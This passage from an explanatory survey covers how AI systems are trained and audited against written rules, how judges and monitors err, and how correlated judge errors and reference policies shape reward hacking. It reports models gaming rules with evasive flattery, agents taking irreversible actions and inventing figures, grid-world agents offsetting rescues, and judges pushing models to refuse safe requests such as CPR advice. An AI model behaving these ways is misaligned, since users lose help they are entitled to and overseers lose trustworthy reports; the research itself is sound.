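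The first rule almost eliminates agreement, but most of the probability moves to the evasive compliment, which breaks no rule. A test of that rule would show 91% compliance, although only 27% of replies correct the mistake. The second rule closes this gap between compliance and correction by deducting 3 points from any reply that leaves the mistake uncorrected. But the developer has to think of evasion before writing the second rule.

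Some omissions are harder to repair this way. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that explicit rules are difficult to write for subjective tasks, such as producing a good essay. They suggest using rules for faults that are easy to detect and human judgements for the rest, but any bias in those judgements would remain.

### Teaching a model the text of the rules

With a rule-based reward, the model never sees the rules and has to work them out from its scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the text itself to models that reason in writing before they answer:

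1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They put the relevant safety rules in the model's instructions and collect its reasoning and answers, which refer to those rules. A reward model with access to the rules filters out poor examples.
3. They delete the rules from the instructions and train the model to reproduce the reasoning and answers. The model thus learns to recall the rules without seeing them.
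4. They use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with the same reward model providing the score.

OpenAI reports that o1, a model trained this way, did better than GPT-4o at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. It also reports strong results in situations unlike those in the safety training. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the method, because o1 reasons before answering and GPT-4o does not. Since the same reward model filters the examples and scores the replies, errors in how it applies a rule would affect both stages.

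More recent work teaches the rules earlier in training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification before fine-tuning them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed. The documents can therefore determine which values a model learns when the examples are consistent with more than one set. Similarly, an explanation of raters' choices would help a reward model learn whether they chose an answer because it was careful or because it contained praise.

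Anthropic combines such documents with reinforcement learning in varied environments and demonstrations of good answers to difficult questions. It reports that all three reduced how often Claude misbehaved in tempting test scenarios unlike its training data.

### How well models follow published rules

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) propose that, at a minimum, a developer's model should satisfy the developer's own rules when judged by the developer's own model. They used GPT-4.1 to write 20 test prompts for each of 118 statements in documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and collected replies from 16 models. By this standard, Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64, where 1 means every reply complied.

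These scores do not measure how often the models fail in everyday use, because Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts that would elicit both good and bad replies. Google's score also depends on 2022 rules for a chatbot called Sparrow. Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google DeepMind's models.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's own later test, which used 596 prompts to cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median grade was at least 6. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, o3 80%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Part of the improvement is expected, because the Model Spec changed after OpenAI had trained the older models. The highest-scoring model was also the grader. The prompts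 are mostly simple, everyday requests, and none has a model act as an agent.

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* reports a harder test, in which an AI auditor pressured models over many turns using 205 requirements from Anthropic's constitution and 197 from OpenAI's Model Spec. The violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. The remaining failures included irreversible actions by agents and invented figures. The improvement may come from training on the rules, better training in general, or models recognising that they are being tested. The audit could not separate these causes.

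GPT-4o failed 28% of OpenAI's easy prompts but had a violation rate of only 11.7% in the adversarial audit. OpenAI's test counted any reply graded below 6 as a failure, while the audit counted only violations confirmed by a second check against the specification. The trend within each test is therefore more informative than either percentage.

A high score also doesn't cover behaviour that the document omits. Chan points out that developers are unlikely to publish a rule describing a secret loyalty built into their model. He also warns that pressure to show compliance could lead developers to make rules vaguer or drop those that are hard for models to follow.

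### Where rules conflict or fall silent

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for gaps in model specs by writing requests that set two reasonable values against each other. They drew pairs from a list of 3,307 values and produced more than 300,000 distinct scenarios. Twelve models answered each one, and another model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 scenarios.

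They then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, with three judge models deciding by majority vote whether each answer complied. All five models failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those where the five disagreed strongly. In a finer breakdown, the rate of all five failing rose from 0.7% at low disagreement to 9.7% at high disagreement. If five models answer in very different ways and every answer breaks a rule, there may be no answer that satisfies every rule.

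In one case, a user asked for information that had legitimate research uses but could also be risky. Refusing conflicted with the principle "assume best intentions", and answering conflicted with the safety rules. In another, a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence. All the models refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested safer alternatives. The judges rated every reply as compliant, so the rules did not distinguish refusals that offered alternatives from those that didn't.

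The scenarios were designed to create conflicts, which must be rarer in ordinary conversations. The scenarios are still useful for finding the clauses that need more work.

### When a rule has several reasonable readings

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift and was told to obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. Two passengers wanted to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic. GPT-4 was trying to follow the first law both when it locked them in the lift for their safety and when it later released them because longer confinement might do more harm than good.

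To measure such ambiguity, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from an Anthropic constitution and asked five open models whether replies in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases, and for the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of cases. Some of the disagreement may come from the rewording, because the original rules asked which of two replies was better, and it is harder to say whether a single reply about an ordinary subject meets such a standard.

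They then took the five rules with the most disagreement and told the judges how to interpret them, using 12 principles from American law. For instance, judges reading a rule narrowly keep to its literal words, and judges reading it broadly consider its purpose. They measured disagreement by entropy, −Σ p · ln p, where p is the share of judges who give each verdict. Entropy is zero when all five judges agree, 0.50 when they split four to one and 0.67 when they split three to two. Judges without guidance had the highest or nearly the highest average entropy on all five rules.

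However, agreement among judges does not make their reading correct. If a rule forbids agreeing with false statements, five judges who read it narrowly would all accept the evasive compliment, and five who read it broadly might all reject it. The developer still has to decide which reading to require.

### Errors made by the judge

A language model can also misapply a clear rule. Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes on replies they had labelled by hand. From the smallest grader to the largest, average accuracy was 44%, 68%, 75% and 94%. Models trained with the smaller graders refused more safe requests.

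A judge can also follow the wording of a rule too closely. One statement in the Model Spec is meant to prevent imminent harm, but it also tells the assistant to give only generic advice and admit its lack of expertise. Ahmed and colleagues found that judges marked replies as violations for explaining how to perform CPR. Using those verdicts as a training reward would discourage advice that could save a life. This restrictive error comes partly from the rule's text and partly from the judge.

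When violations are rare, false reports can outnumber real ones, as with alarms about rare bad actions. They also inflate the measured violation rate. If a model breaks a rule in 2% of its replies and the judge misclassifies 6% of both violating and compliant replies, the measured rate will be 7.8%. Audits of well-behaved models therefore need a second check on flagged cases.

Guo and Wolfe reduced such errors by giving the grader a short note with each prompt, explaining what compliance meant in that case. The notes improved accuracy on sample replies that people had labelled, although in theory the Model Spec should have been enough. Somebody has to write or check a note for every prompt, which is feasible for 596 prompts but not for every conversation a deployed model has.

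### Monitoring against a specification

Network security researchers faced the choice between learned and written reference points more than 20 years ago. Besides anomaly detectors, they had misuse detectors, which look for known attacks. In *Experiences with specification-based intrusion detection*, Uppuluri and Sekar (2001) studied an alternative in which people write down how a program should behave and the monitor flags anything else. Researchers hoped this would detect new attacks, as anomaly detection does, with the accuracy of misuse detection.

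Sekar, Gupta and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Specification-based Anomaly Detection*. Anomaly detection could find novel attacks but raised too many false alarms. Specifications raised few false alarms but caught fewer novel attacks, especially network probing and denial of service, in which an attacker overwhelms a system with traffic. Each request in such a flood can follow the rules, and only the number of requests is abnormal. They therefore proposed combining the two methods.

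Similarly, the rule checker in Fernandez's simulation missed an AI agent's gradual drift because no single action broke a rule. A monitor fitted to the agent's record can detect drift, but it treats any fault already in the record as normal. A specification can catch such a fault if somebody has written a rule against it.

Specifications for AI systems are also less exact than those for network programs. A network protocol defines which message may follow another, and ordinary software can check whether a program complies. Whether an agent has exceeded its user's wishes depends on context, so current monitors often rely on a language model to interpret the rules.

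*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that uses written rules as its reference point. It has a separate rulebook for each kind of problem, including data privacy violations, attempts to hijack an agent's goal and exploits of the agent's available actions. The harassment rulebook is more than 300 lines long. A language model reads the whole rulebook for every conversation, and each rule is meant to settle a borderline case that the others leave open.

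The test cases and the instructions for human labellers also come from the same rulebook. This should make verdicts more consistent, but the tests can then share the rulebook's omissions. If nobody has written a rule about evasive compliments, the monitor will not flag them, the labellers will accept them and no test will include them.

### Giving a team of agents a specification

A specification can also guide agents while they work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this with five Claude models, which often behaved less safely in a team than alone. In one task, a team of agents, with one manager and eight programmers, had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

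No program could meet both of the task's targets, which were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Even if a program treated only those 27 and discharged everyone else, the average cost would be $1,445.

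The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. In some runs, the manager wrote a safety specification and shared it with the programmers before they started. In others, one programmer became the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. The table shows the estimated gain over an ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught. The last column shows how much of that gain is explained by whether agents tested the complete program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

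| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Specification and safety lead | 32 | 62% |

The specification helped modestly, and more with some models than others. It did not lead agents to test the complete program or notice harm more often. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each programmer more cautious about their own part. Having a safety lead worked differently, because it gave one agent the job of checking the finished system.

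The combination was also the most reliable in a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, although it closed only part of the gap for one model. Every gain in safety lowered performance on the other target, so these results show a change in priorities, not a better program overall. The tests covered only Claude models.

### Choosing a baseline for side effects

A designer can also specify a reference point as a state of the world. Nobody can list everything a robot might damage on the way to its goal, so the designer may penalise change in general:

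total reward = task reward − β · d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures the deviation and β sets the weight of the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines in small grid worlds. None depends on past behaviour, so contaminated data cannot distort them, but each can still be wrong.

The simplest baseline is the starting state. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal equally fast with or without touching the dish. Once the person eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent with this baseline knocks the dish off the belt to stop the person from eating it. With this baseline, a harmless change that somebody else wants counts as damage, which is a restrictive error.

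The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never done anything. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. This baseline causes a problem in another grid world, where the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the agent is penalized for an intact vase as a deviation from the baseline. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for the rescue and loses 0.1 points for each later step with the vase intact. Over 20 steps the penalty is 2 points, twice the reward. The agent does best by taking the vase off the belt, collecting the reward, and then putting the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

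The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. After the rescue, the vase is off the belt in the baseline too, so the agent gets no further penalty and has no reason to undo the rescue. But this comparison can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step. By the time it breaks, it is on the belt in the baseline too, so it breaks in both cases. This is a permissive error. One fix is to simulate what would follow from each state if the agent then did nothing, and compare the results.

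The measure of deviation also matters. One option is to check whether the agent can still return to the baseline, but this gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. In a third grid world, the agent has to move a box to reach its goal. Both ways of moving it are irreversible, so under this measure the agent has no reason to avoid pushing the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently.

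Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, averages the loss of access over all possible states. If one push cuts off 3 of 10 states and another cuts off 6, the penalties are 0.3 and 0.6, so the agent prefers the first. In their experiments, an agent using this measure with the stepwise baseline and simulated futures avoided all three kinds of bad behaviour. They do not claim that it completely solves the problem of side effects.

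Doing nothing is not always safe. If an agent is driving a car and "nothing" means letting go of the wheel, the baseline may include a crash. The penalty then does not discourage the agent from causing the same crash. The designer would have to choose a safer default, such as slowing down in the same lane, and that choice requires knowing in advance what is safe in each situation.

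## Independent references and second opinions

If a company doubts that its old assistant is a reliable reference point, it could add another, such as a rival firm's model in the KL penalty or four more reward models beside the one it has. This helps only where the references make different mistakes. Comparing two models that both flatter will not expose the flattery. A reference is independent if its errors do not come from the data, model or process that produced the system it judges. Few references are fully independent, and a second one helps less the more its errors overlap with those of the first.

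### Averaging judges whose errors correlate

Suppose k judges score the same replies. Each judge's error has variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The sum of the errors has variance k · σ² + k(k − 1) · ρ · σ². Averaging divides this by k², which leaves

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With ρ at 0.6 and five judges, the bracket is 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68, so 68% of a single judge's error variance remains. Five independent judges would leave 20%. An unlimited number of judges with ρ at 0.6 would still leave 60%.

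*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) gives a matching formula for accuracy when errors follow a bell curve. If each judge is right 84% of the time and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.6, five judges together are right 89% of the time, and adding more judges never raises accuracy above 90%. Five independent judges would reach 99%.

Disagreement between the judges does not reveal the error that remains after averaging. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part common to all judges and a part specific to that judge. Averaging shrinks only the individual parts, which are also the only source of disagreement. Suppose five judges all score a flattering reply 2 points too high. They would give the same scores if the reply were 2 points better, so no analysis of the scores alone can tell the two cases apart.

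Optimisation exploits any error that remains after averaging. If a model picks the best of N replies by average score, the winning score overstates quality by at most √(2 · v · ln N) on average, according to Afrin and Shihab, where v is the variance of the averaged error. This limit excludes any constant offset for the prompt. For N = 16 and σ = 1, it is 2.4 with one judge, 1.9 with five judges at ρ = 0.6, and 1.1 with five independent judges.

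Measuring the shared error requires an outside standard, which has errors too. If a developer compares the judges with one stronger judge, the stronger judge's random errors can't be told apart from an error that all the others share. A shared error with a true variance of 0.68 would appear to have a variance of 0.98 if the stronger judge's random errors had a variance of 0.3. Two outside standards with unrelated errors solve this problem. Afrin and Shihab recommend standards that work differently, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, instead of two closely related language models.

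### How often language models share mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), when two models on a leaderboard of 71 both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On a leaderboard of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but accurate models also shared more errors even when they had neither in common.

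Random choice is a weak baseline for shared errors, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. The cause of shared errors hardly matters for oversight, though, since a judge that makes the same mistake as a model will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves and underrated those that were more accurate.

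*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine judges on 39 models. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A judge can therefore be biased even when it is a different model from the one it grades. In training, a strong model learned more from a weaker model's labels when the two models were less similar.

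In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated how many independent votes a panel of judges is worth. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would not raise this above 2.6.

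The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member (71.8%). Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, because the test deliberately included items on which people disagreed.

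The average correlation between judges' errors also doesn't determine how often every judge fails at once. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. If all three are independent, they are all wrong in 12.5% of cases. But with the same error rates and zero correlations, they could also all be wrong in 25% of cases, or never. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this rate for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so no method of voting or choosing among their answers could exceed 94.8% accuracy on that set. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail on only about 2% of the problems.

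For two judges, the chance of a shared mistake has an exact formula. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider false claims that the judges wrongly accept with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁ · p₂ + ρ · √[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)]

| First judge's error rate | Second judge's error rate | Correlation | Both accept a false claim |
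|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 4.0% |

If two judges' errors were fully independent, they would share less than half as many mistakes, but choosing a judge from another model family falls far short of that. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairs from different families had an error correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 within families, but they accepted the same false claim almost as often (8.9% against 9.8%). With another method of reading the activations, cross-family pairs accepted the same false claim slightly more often than same-family pairs (8.9% against 8.4%). A developer would usually gain more from a more accurate second judge than from one in a different family.

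Some errors that models share can be detected without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those verdicts are consistent. It therefore detects the fewest shared errors in models that contradict themselves least.

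### What ensembles of reward models fixed

Reward models trained the same way can agree on familiar replies and disagree on new ones. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained from scratch five language models that differed only in random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then made five reward models from each, again changing only the seed. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test pairs. But when two reward models built on different language models scored the same 16 replies, they ranked different ones highest more than half the time on two of the tasks.

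Disagreement among reward models is useful because a reply that exploits one model's mistake may score badly with the others. The researchers combined five reward models at a time, using the average score, the median, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. These ensembles reduced reward hacking, and they worked better when the reward models came from separately trained language models.

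Eisenstein and colleagues found that some faults persisted in every ensemble. Training for factual accuracy made summaries too short, training for general quality made them too long, and assistants overused stock answer formats. The ensemble members had all learned from the same preference data, so using different random seeds could not remove errors that came from that data.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a matching result. As an ensemble grows, the trained policy approaches the best policy for the members' average reward, and the shortfall shrinks as one over the square root of the number of members. If the members share a bias, the policy approaches the best policy for the biased average.

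In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the judgements of several models improved at first at solving school mathematics problems. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, much as happened when the model judged itself. A reward model that does not favour a fault can still spread it, as Hahm and colleagues' external reward models did with a fault that accompanied the best answers.

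### Penalties with several reference policies

A KL penalty can also use more than one reference policy. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution. Each reference policy πᵢ gets a weight αᵢ, the weights add up to one, and the penalty is β · Σ αᵢ · KL(π ‖ πᵢ). The best policy is the same as with a single reference policy proportional to

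π₁(y|x)^α₁ · π₂(y|x)^α₂ · …

This is a weighted geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Reversing the direction of each divergence, to KL(πᵢ ‖ π), replaces it with the ordinary weighted average, α₁ · π₁ + α₂ · π₂ + …

Suppose two equally weighted reference policies show a fault in 90% and 1% of replies. Their geometric mean gives the fault √(0.9 × 0.01) = 0.095 and everything else √(0.1 × 0.99) = 0.315. After rescaling, the fault's share is 0.095/(0.095 + 0.315), or about 23%. The ordinary average is (90% + 1%)/2, or 45.5%. If the reward does not distinguish faulty replies from the rest, the trained policy has the same fault rate as the combined reference used in training.

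| Weight on the better reference | Geometric mean | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 45.5% |
| 0.8 | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |

In log-odds, the geometric mean is a weighted average, so the reference error in the earlier formula becomes the weighted average of the two references' errors. If both references show the fault 90% of the time, both rules leave the rate at 90%.

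With a geometric mean, a single reference can rule out a reply. If any reference with a positive weight gives a reply zero probability, the product is zero and no reward can raise it. A very low probability has nearly the same effect. If the better reference shows the fault once in a million replies, the geometric mean cuts the fault's rate to 0.3%, while the ordinary average leaves it at 45%.

The veto applies equally to good replies, so each additional reference with a veto can remove a kind of good reply as well as a fault. If the old assistant admits uncertainty in only one in a million suitable cases and a newer reference does so in 90%, the old assistant can veto the improvement. The reward for admitting uncertainty would have to be 5.8β higher than the reward for not admitting it for such admissions to appear half the time. The pessimistic imitator described earlier has a stricter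 veto, because it uses the lowest probability that any plausible model gives.

The reversed penalty preserves behaviour found in any of the references, including both rare good behaviour and faults. With β at 1 and a reward that favours the good reply by 5, the 90% and 1% references would leave the fault at 0.2% under the usual penalty but at 8% under the reversed one. The 2025 paper is purely theoretical, so it does not show how closely real training follows either rule. A developer who knows which reference is better can give it more weight, but the formulas do not identify the better one.

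### Adjusting a contaminated detector with outside evidence

An operator who buys an anomaly detector may be unable to clean its training data or retrain it. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, instead correct its output with a second source. Their method, EPHAD, takes an evidence score T(x), which is higher for cases that look more normal, and calculates

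adjusted density = contaminated density · exp(T(x)/β) / Z

This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the contaminated detector as the reference policy and the evidence as the reward. A small β gives more weight to the evidence. The operator subtracts T(x)/β from the original anomaly score.

In the payments example, the repeated fraud scored 3.0 and an unusual legitimate payment scored 4.7, so the detector ranked them in the wrong order. With β at 0.5, the evidence corrects the order if it rates the legitimate payment as more normal than the fraud by at least about 0.83.

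For images, Patra and Ben Taieb used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to compare each photograph with written descriptions of normal and defective objects. For data in tables, their evidence included LOF, a simple detector that checks whether a case lies in a sparser region than its neighbours. They ran LOF on the test data. The results below are AUROC values (guessing gives 0.5) from tests with 10% contamination. The last column is for a version that sets β automatically.

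| Detector and data | Detector alone | Evidence alone | Adjusted, β = 0.5 | Adjusted, automatic β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFLOW, product defects (ViSA) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| PatchCore, product defects (ViSA) | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Reverse Distillation, product defects (RealIAD) | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Isolation Forest, pen-written digits | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

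With CFLOW, the combination beat both of its parts, which shows the benefit of using two references with different errors. PatchCore compares each new image with stored features of its training images. On ViSA, the defects planted in the training images also appeared in the test, which probably explains why PatchCore did worse than guessing. Adding evidence from CLIP restored much of its performance, but CLIP alone would have done better.

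In the last two rows, the evidence was much weaker than the detector, and the adjustment did serious harm. LOF ranked the digits slightly worse than chance, and at β = 0.5 it lowered a good detector's performance from 0.82 to 0.56. Patra and Ben Taieb prove that the adjustment brings the detector closer to the clean distribution only if the average of T/β over truly normal cases exceeds ln Z. To check this, an operator needs some cases known to be normal.

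The automatic version instead gives more weight to whichever is more confident, the detector or the evidence. This almost repaired the result on digits but recovered little on RealIAD. Confidence is also a poor guide when the evidence is confident but wrong. If an operator used users' approval as evidence about the flattering assistant, the adjustment would make flattery look even more normal.

### Correcting biased AI feedback with reliable labels

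Developers often have many comparisons labelled by an AI judge and few labelled by people. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the human labels to estimate the judge's bias and subtracts that bias from the AI labels.

Suppose an AI judge prefers the flattering reply in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On 500 other pairs, the judge prefers flattery in 72% and people prefer it in 62%. The judge's estimated bias is 10 percentage points, so the corrected figure for the large set is 60%. If the judge and people disagree on 14% of pairs, this estimate is about as precise as one from 850 human labels. If they disagree on 37%, it is less precise than one from the 500 human labels alone, because the bias estimate is too noisy.

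Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to the loss in direct preference optimization:

corrected loss = loss on AI-labelled pairs − weighted average of (loss with AI label − loss with human label)

The average covers the pairs that people labelled, which the AI judge must also label. The weights adjust for differences between the human-labelled and AI-labelled sets. If both replies in a pair are of a kind three times as common in the AI-labelled set as in the human-labelled set, that pair counts nine times.

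People must therefore label the pairs independently of the AI judge, on prompts of the same kind, and their labels must represent the preferences the developer wants. The pairs must also include every kind of reply found in the AI-labelled set. If the human-labelled pairs contain no evasive compliments, they provide no evidence about how the judge treats them, and if they contain very few, those few get enormous, unstable weights. If people favour flattery as much as the judge does, the estimated bias is zero and the flattery remains.

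In the experiments, Xia and colleagues gave the AI judges known biases and used reliable labels for 20% of the data. The table shows win rates against the starting model's text for film reviews and against the dataset's reference replies for the other tasks.

| Task | Judge's added bias | Mixed labels, uncorrected | Mixed labels, corrected | All labels reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Towards the first reply listed | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
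| Summaries | Towards longer replies | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | Towards text the judge itself would write | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed about 29% to 55% of the gap to fully reliable labels. On summaries, it still helped when only 5% of the labels (roughly 740 prompts) were reliable, raising the win rate from 67.1% to 69.5%. Scores from a second AI evaluator, not used in training, showed almost no difference at 5% but did show the gain on summaries at 20%. The gain in dialogue was small compared with the uncertainty.

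These tests show that the method can remove a bias relative to a chosen standard, but no human supplied that standard. A sentiment model provided the reliable labels for film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 provided them for the other tasks and also judged the results. The main comparisons leave out a model trained on the reliable labels alone, and the biased judges agreed with those labels only 63% to 67% of the time, so it is unclear how much the biased judges' labels added.

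### Priors set before any behaviour is seen

A reference chosen before data collection cannot inherit the data's faults. The simplest choice is a uniform policy, which gives every possible reply the same probability. With a constant π₀, the usual KL penalty acts as a bonus for randomness, and the best policy is proportional to exp(r/β), so only the reward determines which replies become common.

In the choice between flattering and correcting, a uniform reference gives flattery a 50% probability, while the old assistant gives it 80%. Suppose the reward model overrates flattery by 0.85, β is 1, and the two replies are otherwise equally good. The trained policy would then flatter 70% of the time with the uniform reference and 90% of the time with the old assistant as the reference. The uniform reference removes the fault inherited from the old assistant but doesn't correct the reward model's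 mistake.

A uniform reference also gives up everything useful in the old model. A uniform policy over all possible strings of words makes a clear answer no more likely than a string of gibberish. If one string in 10^100 were readable (an invented figure), the reward for readable strings would have to be 230β higher than for gibberish to make them half of the output. The reward model would also have to score gibberish correctly, although its training data contains hardly any. A uniform reference therefore suits small sets of actions much better than free text.

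Even a uniform policy depends on a choice about how to count the options. If the list contains two flattering replies and one corrective reply, a uniform policy flatters 67% of the time.

A developer could use the uniform policy as one of two references, but this would weaken the old model's good tendencies along with its bad ones. With two possible replies and equal weights, the geometric mean of the references halves the old model's log-odds. A fault that appeared in 90% of replies falls to 75%, but a disastrous reply that appeared once in a thousand times rises to about 3%.

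Patra and Ben Taieb note that researchers in anomaly detection often assume anomalies are spread uniformly, which makes any case that is rare under normal conditions suspicious. If they assumed instead that normal behaviour was uniform, every case would get the same score and the detector could not rank them. Assuming uniform anomalies requires no examples of bad behaviour, but it fits repeated frauds badly because they cluster in one place.

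A prior can also describe how common a fault might be, which data can then update. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible at the start, the estimate after seeing t faults in n replies is (t + 1)/(n + 2). A fault that never appeared in 98 replies gets an estimate of 1% instead of zero, which allows for the possibility that the record missed it. But after 800 flattering replies in 1,000, the estimate is 79.9%, so the prior has almost no effect when a fault is very common in the record.
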